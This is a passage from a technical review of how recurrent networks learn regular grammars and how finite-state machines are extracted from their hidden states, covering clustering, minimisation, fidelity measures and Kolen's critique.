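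An untrained network's hidden states already differ between the two sequences, because P and T affect them differently. Training on the middle of the sequence then shrinks this difference. Until the third S, the right prediction in both sequences is another S, so error correction makes the states more alike. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call this "homogenizing". In some cases the total error first fell and then rose sharply, as the network got better at predicting the shared letters but lost the small difference it needed at the end.

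The network learned the two sequences accurately only after about 10,000 epochs and a very long plateau in the error. The researchers also trained networks with 7, 15, 30 and 120 hidden units on versions with 2, 4, 6 and 12 letters in the middle. Larger networks learned faster, especially with longer gaps, but at every size the number of epochs needed grew exponentially with the length of the gap. This is roughly what one would expect if each shared letter shrinks the mark by a constant factor.

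However, the experiment tests counting as well as memory for the first letter. The network has to recognise which S is the last, since every earlier S should lead to a prediction of another S. Repeated input makes the states more alike, so counting the Ss gets harder as the run gets longer. The network may have needed some of the 10,000 epochs to learn to count. Varied letters in the middle would have separated the two difficulties.

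### A grammar inside a grammar

In the group's next task, the middle of each string varied. Each string began with T or P, continued with a string from a version of the Reber grammar, and ended with the same letter it had begun with. For example, TPVVT and PPVVP both contain the embedded string PVV. The researchers compared this to English sentences such as "The dogs that chased the cat are very playful", where "are" has to agree with "dogs" despite the clause between them. They removed the S and T loops from the embedded grammar to keep the strings short.

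In the symmetrical version, every choice inside the embedded string was fifty-fifty whichever letter had come first. After training a fifteen-unit network on 900,000 strings, the group tested it on 20,000 more and looked at its prediction for the final letter. They scored it with the Luce ratio, a measure from psychology:

```
Luce ratio = highest output activation / sum of all output activations
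```

If the ratio was below 0.6, the trial counted as a miss because no letter was clearly favoured. At 0.6 or above, it counted as a hit if the favoured letter was right and an error if it was wrong. For example, with T at 0.7, P at 0.2 and 0.1 spread over the other units, the ratio is 0.7, so the trial is a hit if the string began with T. With T and P both at 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 and the trial is a miss.

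A network that retained no information about the first letter but had learned everything else would give T and P equal activations, so almost all its responses would be misses. The baseline is therefore close to 0% hits rather than 50%. The network scored 75% hits, 18.7% misses and 6.3% errors, so when it favored one letter, that letter was correct about 92% of the time. It did best on embedded strings of three or four letters and worse on longer ones. Strings that short make up five eighths of the total, which raises the overall score.

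The asymmetrical version gave the two branches slightly different statistics. According to the paper, in strings that began with T, the network met X at node 3 with a probability of 0.8 during training, and in strings that began with P, it met P at node 4 with a probability of 0.8. All other choices stayed at fifty-fifty. (These figures imply an average string of about 7.6 letters, but the paper gives 5.8. That fits if the 0.8 belonged to the other arrow out of each node. Either way, the branches differed.)

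The researchers then tested the network on strings from the symmetrical grammar, so that the embedded letters could not indicate the first letter, and it scored 100% hits.

The change works because it makes the first letter useful before the end of the string. Every embedded string passes through node 3 or node 4, where the best prediction now depends on the branch. Throughout the string, at most two letters separate one such prediction from the next. The network no longer has to carry an unused trace of the first letter across the whole string, because error correction keeps renewing that trace.

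The size of the improvement depends on the details. In their 1989 report, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had kept both loops, each with a probability of 0.3, and used weaker biases at more nodes:

| Report | Branch statistics in training | Result on balanced test strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Identical | No correct choice above the threshold, after 2.4 million presentations |
| 1989 | 0.6 against 0.4 at three choices, reversed in the other branch | Correct in more than two thirds of trials |
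| 1991 | Identical | 75% hits |
| 1991 | 0.8 against 0.5 at one node in each branch | 100% hits |

Both pairs differ in the same direction, but the symmetrical network went from complete failure to 75% without the loops. The reports describe one network for each condition, so they don't show how much the scores vary with the random starting weights. The 1991 paper calls the statistical differences "rather small", which describes the 1989 biases better than a change from 0.5 to 0.8.

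### How the first letter shades later states

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then clustered the hidden states recorded inside the embedded strings. The first letter of each string was the one to remember. The state after TPVP was closer to the state after PPVP than to the state after TPV, so position in the embedded string affected the state more than the first letter did. The researchers describe the first letter as "shading" the states that follow it. Similarly, in Elman's plots, singular and plural subjects led to nearly parallel paths through the same relative clause.

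A finite-state machine cannot represent slight variations of a single state, so to predict the final letter it needs two complete copies of the embedded grammar, one for strings that began with T and one for strings that began with P. Nothing links a node in one copy to the corresponding node in the other. A more powerful machine could store the embedded grammar once and call it as a subroutine, keeping a record of where to return. The network instead handles both branches with largely the same weights, because corresponding states are similar, and the small difference between them determines the final prediction.

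Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called this kind of network a graded state machine. It changes state with each symbol it reads, like a finite-state machine, but its states can be more or less alike, and their similarity affects what it does next.

The main advantage of overlapping states is that what the network learns about an embedded string in one branch mostly applies in the other. The overlap also helps with new strings, as in the earlier test on the 22 held-out strings, because a history the network has never read tends to produce a state close to familiar ones. The researchers add that such a machine does not get stuck at an illegal letter and can recover as the string continues, though they give no measurements of this. Capacity is not a problem, since fifteen units with only four distinguishable values each allow 4^15 patterns, more than a billion.

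The disadvantage is that no part of the state stands for one fact alone. In the network trained with the eight-letter limit, no unit holds the length of the string. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note that the network treats length limits exactly like any other atypical case, by attaching different predictions to particular states, so changing one number would not raise the limit to nine. The embedded-grammar network also has no separate store that keeps the first letter unchanged while the network reads the embedded string. The trace of that letter shares its units with everything else the network is tracking, so each new letter can weaken it.

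### When the best predictor needs graded states

The grading described so far comes from the way the network works, not from the grammar. Someone who knows the Reber grammar and has read a string from the beginning always knows the current node. Six exact states would therefore be enough, or two for each embedded node in the longer task.

Other sources leave even a perfect observer uncertain. A hidden Markov model moves between states at random and emits a symbol at each move, and the observer receives only the symbols. (The literature calls its states hidden states too. They are source states here, to keep them apart from the network's activations.) The best an observer can do is to keep a probability for each source state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, η. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give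 the rule for updating it after a symbol x:

```
η_new = η T(x) / ( η T(x) 1 )
```

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the source moves from state i to state j while emitting x. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the denominator is also the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand.

Their main example, called Mess3, has three source states and the symbols a, b and c. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, print its matrices. With their settings, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that belongs to the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Starting from equal probabilities, the rule gives:

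| Symbols read | Belief in source states 1, 2, 3 | Probability that a comes next |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.67 |
| aa | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.76 |
| ab | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.35 |
| aab | 0.54, 0.42, 0.04 | 0.47 |
| bab | 0.12, 0.86, 0.02 | 0.19 |

After aab, the b may mean that the source has moved to state 2, or it may be a stray symbol from state 1. After bab, the stray symbol was more likely the a. The last two rows both end in ab, but the correct probability of a is more than twice as high after aab as after bab. A network therefore predicts better here if its state keeps a trace of the older symbol.

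Longer histories keep producing new belief states without end, so no finite-state machine predicts Mess3 perfectly, even though the source has only three states. Each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the source's current state, and for Mess3 these points form a fractal. A cluster tree of the points would still split into groups, but no cut would give the true number of belief states, which is infinite.

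Riechers and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks arrange their hidden states in this way. They trained plain recurrent networks, with four layers of 64 units, on sequences of eight symbols from Mess3 and three other sources. They also trained transformers and two kinds of gated recurrent network on the same data. For each network, they used linear regression to look for a single fixed map from the activations to the correct belief states. These maps fitted well after training but poorly in networks with random weights. The comparison matters because the architectural bias can produce fractal clusters without training, so the clusters alone are weak evidence of learning. Shai and colleagues also cite a 2024 replication in recurrent networks by Keenan Pepper.

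A simple network may be enough to predict well. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports near-optimal prediction from recurrent networks whose hidden units have no squashing function. It also finds low-dimensional representations of the source-state probabilities in the trained networks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models.

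Belief states can also differ when the next-symbol probabilities are the same, much like nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar. Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer keeps such states apart when it is trained on a source with 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31).

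The regression shows only that the activations contain the beliefs. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to carry out the update.

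## Turning clusters into a finite-state machine

A cluster tree sorts hidden states into groups, but a finite-state machine also needs a rule for moving from one state to the next. With that rule, the machine can accept or reject strings that weren't used to build it, which makes this interpretation of the network testable. The transitions also help decide where to cut the tree.

### From recorded states to transitions

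Extraction starts from a trained network with frozen weights and usually goes like this:

```
1. run the network on sample strings and store every hidden state
2. divide the stored states into groups
3. for each letter read, record the group before, the letter and the group after
4. where one group and one letter lead to several groups, resolve the conflict
5. mark the starting group and the accepting groups
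6. merge groups that no continuation can tell apart
7. compare the machine with the network on new and longer strings
```

The starting group is the one that contains the hidden state after the start marker. A group is accepting if the network accepts the strings that end there, which a Reber network does by predicting the end marker. Sometimes the network accepts at some of a group's states and rejects at others. In their k-means extractions, Merrill and Tsilivis label such a group by the majority of its states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, call a group accepting if the network accepts at even one of its states.

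The sample has to contain every transition the machine needs, so finer groups require more data. If the groups match the nodes of the Reber grammar, the strings TSXXTVPS and PVV are enough, since together they use all ten lettered arrows. If each arrow has its own group instead, as the tree from the fifteen-unit network suggested for most nodes, the machine needs eighteen transitions, and the two strings contain only eleven. A machine built from them would reject TXS, because neither string has an X straight after the opening T.

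A missing transition normally leads to the dead state, which is correct if the letter is illegal but wrong if the letter is legal and the sample missed it.

### When one cluster holds two nodes

Suppose the clustering puts nodes 1 and 3 into one group, C, and gives every other node its own. The recorded transitions out of C then conflict:

| Letter | From a state at node 1 | From a state at node 3 |
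|---|---|---|
| S | back to C (node 1) | to node 5 |
| X | back to C (node 3) | to node 2 |

One fix is to keep whichever transition came first. If the first string was TSXXTVPS, both S and X lead from C back to C. Given TXXVV, the machine enters C on the T, stays there for both Xs, and has no transition for the V, so it rejects this legal string and every other string that passes through C. It accepts only strings made of P, then any number of Ts, then VV, which are a quarter of all strings when every choice is fifty-fifty.

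Keeping the most frequent transition would not reliably help. A random string visits nodes 1 and 3 once each on average, and X follows half of the visits to each, so the two X transitions are about equally common, as are the two S transitions.

The machine could also keep both transitions and accept a string if any route through it succeeds. It would then accept TXXVV, but also TS and TXVV, which are illegal.

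Splitting C into one group for node 1 and another for node 3 repairs the fault. In the invented states used earlier to illustrate clustering, BT and BTS are at node 1, while BTX and BPVP are at node 3. An X takes the first pair back to C and the second pair to node 2, so the two pairs can be told apart by their transitions. The third hidden unit is at 0.25 or below for BT and BTS and at 0.60 or above for BTX and BPVP, so a boundary at 0.4 separates them. After the split, the T from the start leads to the node 1 group, the first X to the node 3 group, and the second X to node 2, from which VV completes the string.

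This doesn't require knowing the grammar. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* describes an automatic version, which fits a classifier to separate the conflicting members of a group. Splitting a group can create new conflicts in the groups that lead into it, so the program puts those groups back in the queue. It also ignores transitions that occur less often than a chosen threshold, on the assumption that they are noise. If the threshold is too high, the program also deletes rare but legal transitions.

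Splitting works only if the hidden states differ, and they barely differed in the three-unit networks that failed to distinguish the two Xs. A finite-state machine that accurately describes such a network should make the same mistake.

### Merging groups that behave alike

Groups that are too fine cause less trouble, provided the sample covers their transitions. Take the ten groups suggested earlier for the fifteen-unit network, which divide nodes 1, 2 and 3 by incoming arrow. With the dead state added, a standard minimisation first separates accepting groups from all the others. It then keeps splitting any set whose members go to different sets on the same letter:

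| Round | Sets of groups |
|---|---|
| Start | node 5 / everything else |
| 1 | node 5 / both groups for node 3 / node 4 / everything else |
| 2 | as before, with both groups for node 1 and all three groups for node 2 now in sets of their own |
| 3 | as before, with the start and the dead state now separate |

Round 1 isolates node 3, because S leads from it to node 5, and node 4, because V leads from it to node 5. A final round changes nothing, and the ten groups have become the six nodes. The procedure doesn't use the distance between hidden states, so it can merge two clusters for node 1 even if they lie on distant branches of the tree.

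The sets that remain are the classes of equivalent histories. This follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020) states in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. A finite-state machine can recognise a language exactly when the histories fall into finitely many of these classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class.

Checking for conflicts is a better way to choose where to cut a cluster tree than looking for a wide gap. In the invented example, a cut at 0.6 merges nodes 1 and 3 and produces the conflict above. Cuts at 0.3 and 0.1 both avoid it. The cut at 0.1 also splits node 3, but minimisation would undo that split. A researcher can lower the cut until the conflicts stop, but lowering it all the way would give every history its own state, and the machine would accept only the strings in the sample.

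### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity measures how often the machine A agrees with the network R on a set of test strings:

```
fidelity = number of strings on which A and R give the same answer / number of strings
```

Fidelity, the share of strings on which the network and the machine agree, differs from the accuracy of either. If each is right on 95% of strings, their fidelity could be anywhere from 90%, if they never err on the same string, to 100%, if they always do. An extracted machine may even be more accurate than its network. Muškardin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Qinglong Wang and others in which the extracted rules classified long strings better than the networks did. Such a machine is useful as a classifier, but it does not describe what the network does on the strings where they disagree.

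The choice of test strings matters as much for the extracted machine as for the network. Only about 0.2% of the random strings that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used were grammatical, so a machine that rejected everything would agree with their perfect-scoring network on about 99.8% of them. Including near misses and a reasonable proportion of grammatical strings makes the test harder. The test should also include strings longer than those used in the extraction, because errors in the loops may not show on short ones. Merrill and Tsilivis built their machines from strings of 10 letters and tested them on 1,000 strings of up to 50.

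### Grids, centres and trees

In the early 1990s, Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues extracted machines from networks using a grid. They cut each unit's range into q equal parts, which divided the space of hidden states into boxes, and made every box that contained a recorded hidden state a state of the machine. This method doesn't require computing distances or guessing the number of machine states, and any new hidden state can be assigned to a box immediately.

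Even a very coarse grid can work. Splitting each unit's range at 0.5 puts the four hidden states that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues printed for B, BT, BTX and BTXX into four different boxes. It also separates the nodes correctly on the invented states. But a grid's boundaries don't depend on where the states lie, and dividing each range into quarters puts a boundary between BT and BTS, the closest pair of invented states.

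Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, object that the number of boxes may grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. If each unit's range is cut in half, three units give 8 boxes and fifteen give 32,768. The machine can't include more boxes than there are recorded states, but with many units, a box may contain too few states to show all its transitions.

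K-means places its groups where the data are. It starts with k centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It is fast, and a new hidden state goes in the group with the nearest centre. However, someone has to choose k, and the result can depend on where the centres start.

Hou and Zhou use a version with more careful starting positions. They also try adding extra coordinates for the string each state comes from and its position in that string, since states close in time tend to be close in space. This seems risky for extraction. Unless someone scales the extra coordinates down, the points for the sixth letters of two different strings are at least 8.5 apart, however similar their hidden states, so equivalent histories from different strings may never share a cluster.

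Hierarchical clustering, which René Alquézar and Alberto Sanfeliu applied to the problem in 1994, produces a series of divisions from one calculation, so it suits the strategy of lowering the cut until the conflicts stop. However, it has to compare every pair of states and needs an extra rule to assign a new state to a cluster.

### Building discrete states during training

Das and Mozer point out in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that training takes no account of a division made afterward, so the hidden states may not form natural clusters, and the division may fail to group hidden states that do the same job. On long strings, the network may also drift from one machine state's region into another's.

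In 1993, Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth kept small errors from building up by rounding the hidden state to the nearest corner of the cube at every step of training. But most small changes to the weights don't change the rounded state, and a few make it jump, so ordinary gradient descent has no useful slope to follow.

Das and Mozer's network, DOLCE, rounds gradually. It treats every hidden state h as a noisy copy of one of a limited number of true states c_i, with noise that follows a bell curve N of width σ_i. If q_i is the prior probability of true state i, then:

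```
p(i | h) = q_i N(h; c_i, σ_i) / Σ_j q_j N(h; c_j, σ_j)
h_new    = Σ_i p(i | h) c_i
```

The network uses h_new in place of h from then on. If a single hidden unit has equally likely true states at 0.2 and 0.6 and an activation of 0.3, a width of 0.2 gives an h_new of 0.31, so the clustering barely changes the state. A width of 0.05 gives 0.20, effectively the true state. Training narrows the curves as the error falls, so the states change from continuous to discrete. Gradient descent adjusts the true states along with the weights, and a penalty on the spread of the q_i removes true states that the task does not need.

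Das and Mozer trained their networks on the seven Tomita languages with only 50 to 150 strings, none longer than 10 symbols, and tested them on 3,000 others. They averaged the results of ten networks for each method and language. Their method, DOLCE, generalised better than a network without clustering, a network with rigid rounding, and a network whose states they clustered after training.

This makes DOLCE a good way to obtain a finite-state machine. It is less useful for studying an ordinary simple recurrent network, because DOLCE's states are discrete by design.

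### Deciding that two histories are equivalent

Clustering treats two histories as equivalent when their hidden states are close, and mistakes show up only later, in the transitions. Other methods use the network's behaviour earlier.

The state merging that Merrill and Tsilivis used to count states during training is also a method of extraction. Its starting point, the tree of histories (or prefix tree), classifies the sample correctly but accepts nothing new. Two histories merge only if the network classifies them alike and the cosine between their hidden states is above 1 − κ. Merrill and Tsilivis set κ to 0.01, which would work on the invented states:

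| Pair of histories | Nodes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BT and BTS | 1 and 1 | 0.996 |
| BTX and BPVP | 3 and 3 | 0.993 |
| BT and BTX | 1 and 3 | 0.909 |

At κ = 0.1, the program would also merge BT with BTX. The acceptance check would not prevent this, because neither history is a complete string. The check compares the two histories only on the empty continuation, so the program has to rely on the hidden states for all other continuations.

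It is safer to set κ too small than too large, because minimisation can remove surplus states. For the language (ab)*, which consists of repetitions of ab, Merrill and Tsilivis used a small κ and got a large but correct machine, which minimisation reduced to the right two states. With κ = 0.5, their machine accepted only the empty string.

With prefix trees built from 300 strings, state merging found the correct machine for the first six Tomita languages in every run and averaged 99.6% agreement with the network on the seventh. K-means with 20 clusters and majority voting also succeeded on the first six, but scored 57.4% on the seventh, which is roughly chance. Majority voting was the only way of resolving conflicts tested with k-means, so the comparison doesn't show whether k-means with splitting would have failed too.

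Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav (2018) instead ask the network directly about continuations. They adapted L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It keeps a table of histories and continuations, and fills each cell by running the network on the combined string. For a network that has learned the Reber grammar, part of the table would be:

| History | + nothing | + S | + XS |
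|---|---|---|---|
| T | reject | reject | accept |
| TS | reject | reject | accept |
| TX | reject | accept | reject |

T and TS have the same row, so they share a state, while TX needs another. This applies the definition of equivalent histories to only the continuations tried so far. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the hidden states form clusters.

When the table gives a complete machine, L* has to check whether that machine is equivalent to the network. Nobody can compare the two on every string, so Weiss and colleagues look for disagreements between the machine and a coarse division of the network's hidden states. When they find one, they run the network on the strings in question. Either the machine is wrong, and L* gets a counterexample to learn from, or the division is too coarse, and the program splits it further.

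Merrill and Tsilivis report that the method recovered correct machines for all seven Tomita languages. They note that equivalence checks may require a lot of computation, while state merging needs only a fixed set of strings. Failing to find a counterexample also does not prove that none exists.

CrySSMEx, which Henrik Jacobsson published in 2006, revises its clusters as it builds the machine. It starts with a very coarse division of the hidden states and treats the machine as probabilistic wherever a group and a letter do not determine the next group. It splits those groups, merges groups that behave equivalently, and can stop once every transition is certain. This produces a series of increasingly detailed machines, so the method can provide approximate machines even when no small exact one exists.

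### Testing the clustering hypothesis

All the methods that start from distances assume that hidden states cluster by their role in the grammar. This assumption has some theoretical support. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* cites a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a finite-state language must organise its states to correspond with the machine. The proof does not show that a clustering program will find this organisation. Kolen also warned that dividing a continuous space into groups loses information.

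Muškardin and colleagues tested the assumption on 59 languages for which they knew the smallest machine, which had at most 12 states. For each language, they trained simple recurrent networks with two kinds of unit and two kinds of gated network, all in three sizes, and trained each combination twice. Of the 1,416 networks, 1,350 classified at least 80% of new strings correctly. They ran about 2,000 strings through each network, clustered the roughly 10,000 hidden states, and labelled each hidden state with the state the true machine would be in at the same point in the string.

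They scored each cluster by its ambiguity. If s(q) is the share of the cluster's members that belong to true state q, then:

```
ambiguity = − Σ over q of s(q) × log s(q)
```

The base of the logarithm is the number of true states, so a pure cluster scores 0 and an even mixture of all the states scores 1. The overall score weights the clusters by size. These are some of the results, where n is the number of true states:

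| Method | Networks with zero ambiguity (of 1,350) | Mean ambiguity | Mean number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, given the labels | 1,235 | 0.004 | 8 |
| K-means, k = n | 49 | 0.395 | 8.5 |
| K-means, k = 2n | 209 | 0.200 | 16 |
| K-means, k = 4n | 432 | 0.068 | 33 |
| K-means, k = 8n | 783 | 0.018 | 67 |
| Mean shift, narrow setting | 1,331 | 0.005 | 391 |

(The mean for logistic regression comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a figure ten times smaller.)

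Logistic regression, which draws flat boundaries between the labelled states, separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks. Most networks therefore kept the true states apart, but seldom as one compact cluster each. K-means found a perfect match in under 4% of networks with exactly n clusters, and in 58% with 8n. The machines that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from perfect clusterings had more states than necessary, but minimisation reduced them to the true machines. The fifteen-unit Reber network, which had several clusters for one node, now looks typical.

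Mean shift, which looks for peaks in the density of the states, did even better than logistic regression. But the researchers gave it only about 2,500 states per network, and it produced an average of almost 400 clusters and a maximum of more than 1,400. Many of these clusters contain very few states, and a cluster with only one state always has zero ambiguity.

A clustering with low ambiguity can also produce a seriously faulty machine. Suppose a Reber clustering is perfect except that nodes 1 and 3 share a cluster. That cluster has an ambiguity of 0.39, and the weighted score for random strings is about 0.11, but the machine that keeps the first transitions accepts only a quarter of the legal strings.

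Some of the conditions favoured clustering. Muškardin and colleagues set k from the size of the true machine, which an investigator usually doesn't know, and they scored the clusters on the same states used to form them. But they also included networks with imperfect accuracy, and in the three networks they followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose. Zeng and Smyth had seen clusters become unstable on longer strings, while Muškardin and colleagues found no increase in ambiguity on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, as long as the network stayed accurate.

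They also built networks by hand with one cluster for every pair of true state and letter, added noise to the weights, and trained them again. Of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy, k-means succeeded on 4 with k = n and on 90 with k = 6n. No language in the study had more than six letters, so 6n clusters were enough to give every pair its own cluster.

Joshua Michalenko and colleagues had looked for a more direct link in 2019. They also knew the true machine, and they trained decoders to map hidden states to its states. According to Muškardin and colleagues, linear decoders were sufficient, but some of the machine's states had to be grouped first. For example, a decoder that could not separate nodes 1 and 3 would output "node 1 or 3". The transitions from that combined state would conflict as those from C do, so the result is an approximate machine in which one letter can lead to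 several states.

### A grammar from a children's reader

In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues tried to extract a finite-state machine from a network trained on real sentences. They took 106 short sentences from a 1950s primary school reader, replaced each word with one of nine categories, such as noun or verb, and added a marker at the end of each sentence. A simple recurrent network with nine hidden units learned to predict the next category. They clustered its 642 hidden states by k-means and, when transitions conflicted, kept the most frequent one.

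| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Network | 69% |
| Extracted machine, 8 states | 54% |
| Extracted machine, 18 states | 60% |
| Table using the last two categories | 62% |
| Table using the last three categories | 72% |

All these scores come from the training text, so they don't show how well the predictors would do on new sentences. They also reveal little about the machine's fidelity to the network. The network is correct on 69% of predictions and the 18-state machine on 60%, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of predictions but could disagree on as many as 71%.

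The eight-state machine is still informative because its diagram shows that the clusters distinguished early nouns from late ones. Three of its states follow a noun, at average positions of about 3, 6 and 6.5 words into the sentence. A table of category sequences does not show this distinction. However, the table that used the last two categories was slightly more accurate than the 18-state machine and needed 42 rules, compared with the machine's 62 transitions.

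When the machine had no transition for a situation, Schellhammer and colleagues moved it to a fixed "rescue" state, usually one typical of the start of a sentence, and predicted a noun. When they cut a ten-state machine from 45 transitions to 23 by removing the rarer ones, its score fell only from 53% to 51%, so a few common patterns accounted for most of its correct predictions.

### Numbers as input

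A machine with one transition for each letter cannot read measurements, because they can take infinitely many values. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label the transitions with intervals instead. In their version of the language (ab)*, a number from 0 to 10 replaces each a, and a negative number no lower than −10 replaces each b.

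Their method extends the state merging of Merrill and Tsilivis. The researcher first divides the possible inputs into classes. Histories whose inputs fall into the same classes in the same order share a state in the prefix tree, and that state stores a box containing all their hidden states. The program then merges two states if they are both accepting or both rejecting and the centres of their boxes, as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. If two histories share a state in the tree but the network accepts only one of them, the input classes are too coarse, and the researcher has to try finer ones.

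Slimi and colleagues report 100% fidelity and machines of one to four states for all seven Tomita languages, in both the original and the numerical versions. These figures replace earlier ones affected by programming errors. In the numerical version, only the sign of each number matters, so dividing the inputs at zero turns the task back into one with two letters. The harder case, in which nobody knows where to divide the inputs, remains untested.

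### Machines that rewrite words

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Michael Ginn, Alexis Palmer and Mans Hulden applied clustering to ordinary language data. A transducer is a finite-state machine that writes output as it reads input. Given "run" and tags for the third person singular present, for example, it should produce "runs". The researchers trained simple recurrent networks for such tasks with a penalty that encourages each step to shrink differences between hidden states. They then grouped the states by k-means and split the groups with conflicting transitions. Two other clustering methods gave no clear benefit, perhaps because the splitting repairs many of the faults in the initial clusters.

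For inflection, they compare the extracted transducers with ones that linguistics students wrote by hand, which took roughly forty hours each. They print scores for 22 languages. The extracted transducers matched the handwritten ones in two of these and came within five percentage points in seven more. One of the two matches, Tajik, was tested on only 16 words. In Ingrian, the extracted transducer got 44% of words right and the handwritten one got 93%.

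Predicting pronunciation from spelling was much harder, with scores from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. The c in "cat" and the c in "cent" need different outputs, but the network has to produce its output before it reads the next letter. Splitting the clusters differently cannot fix this, because the hidden state does not yet contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

These scores measure the transducers' accuracy against the correct answers, not their fidelity to the networks. They also don't measure how easy the transducers are to understand. For Cebuano, the extracted and handwritten transducers were both 86.5% accurate, but the extracted one had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30. Minimisation had already merged all interchangeable states. Some of the extra states may differ only in when they write a letter, because the procedure treats each input-output pair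 as a single symbol. Others may reflect distinctions that the network made but the students didn't need.

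## How cluster readings mislead and how to check them

Extraction from clusters assumes that nearby hidden states will lead to the same predictions from then on. The equations of a recurrent network don't guarantee this. In *Fool's Gold*, a 1993 critique of extraction, Kolen described a three-unit network for which the assumption is false.

### Nearby states that come apart

The network has fixed weights and no input, so its next state depends only on its current one. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which most clustering programs would put in one group. All of them gave A at the start and B one step later. Their outputs first differed at step seven, when the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B. They all gave A again at step ten, but by step 50 they had spread over the whole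 region in which the network moves, called its attractor.

One of Kolen's simpler examples is easier to follow by hand. A number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step and drops its whole part. The output is A below 1/3, C above 2/3 and B in between. Take the starting points 0.300 and 0.301:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
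| Output | A | B | A | B | C | B | A | B | C |
| Second point | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |
| Output | A | B | A | B | C | B | A | B | A |

The gap doubles each time, and at step 8 the outputs differ. If the three intervals were made into machine states, A would sometimes be followed by A and sometimes by B. The machine would look random although the rule is exact. Narrower intervals don't help, because each one doubles in width and so always spreads over more than one interval of the original size. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

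The warning sign is conflicting transitions that come back after every split. When a cluster merely combines nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar, one split ends the conflict. To check for divergence directly, a researcher can start the network from many states in one cluster, feed it the same letters from each, and record the largest distance between the resulting states at every step. Kolen plotted this distance for his network and found that it grew exponentially until the points filled the attractor. The researcher should also compare the network's predictions, since states can move apart without changing them.

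A quick test that uses only the weights can also rule out divergence. The contraction bound for logistic units excludes it if the context weights cannot stretch any vector by a factor of more than 4. If the factor is larger, the test is inconclusive. The test has to use the final weights because training can raise the factor above its small initial value.

*Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports no conflicting transitions in any of its experiments and attributes this to continuity, meaning that the network maps close states to close states. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kolen's network is continuous too. A network that shrinks the differences between states would explain the result better. Marzouk conjectures that finite-state machines approximate a network well when its weights have a small stretching factor. But if a network shrinks every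 difference, its state eventually reflects only the latest letters. The latest two letters are enough for the Reber grammar but not for parity, where the network must keep odd and even histories apart through any number of 0s.

### Trained networks with stable regions

A network can meet both demands if it shrinks differences within a region and keeps the regions apart. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such regions in networks with two or three recurrent units trained to imitate small machines. They covered the state space with a grid of points, hundreds to a side, and started the network from each one. They then grouped the points that gave the same outputs on a set of test sequences. They did not use distance to group the points, yet the regions were connected and simple in shape.

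They then fed the network one letter repeatedly. Where the machine had a loop from a state back to itself, the hidden state settled on a single point inside the matching region. Where the machine cycled through five states, the network settled into a cycle of five points. Hidden states near these points move closer together, whereas in Kolen's network they moved apart.

The same paper warns that a network that fails on long strings can still yield the right machine, because its regions work correctly at first and break down as a letter repeats. Detecting this failure requires testing the network itself on long strings, since the extracted machine will handle them correctly.

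In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) ran their networks on very long strings. They trained simple recurrent networks with 20 hidden units on nine small languages, including the seven Tomita languages, and on adding numbers digit by digit. During training they added noise to the input of each hidden unit. This noise changes a unit's output much less near the limits of its range than in the middle, so training pushed the active units to −1 or 1.

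For the third Tomita language, only four units stayed active, and the hidden states formed eight tight clusters. Minimisation reduced them to the correct five. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks for each problem on strings of at most 100 symbols, and report that accuracy stayed at 100% on strings of a million symbols. They also used random noise to push the hidden states out of their clusters, sometimes beyond the range a unit can normally reach, and the states returned within a few steps.

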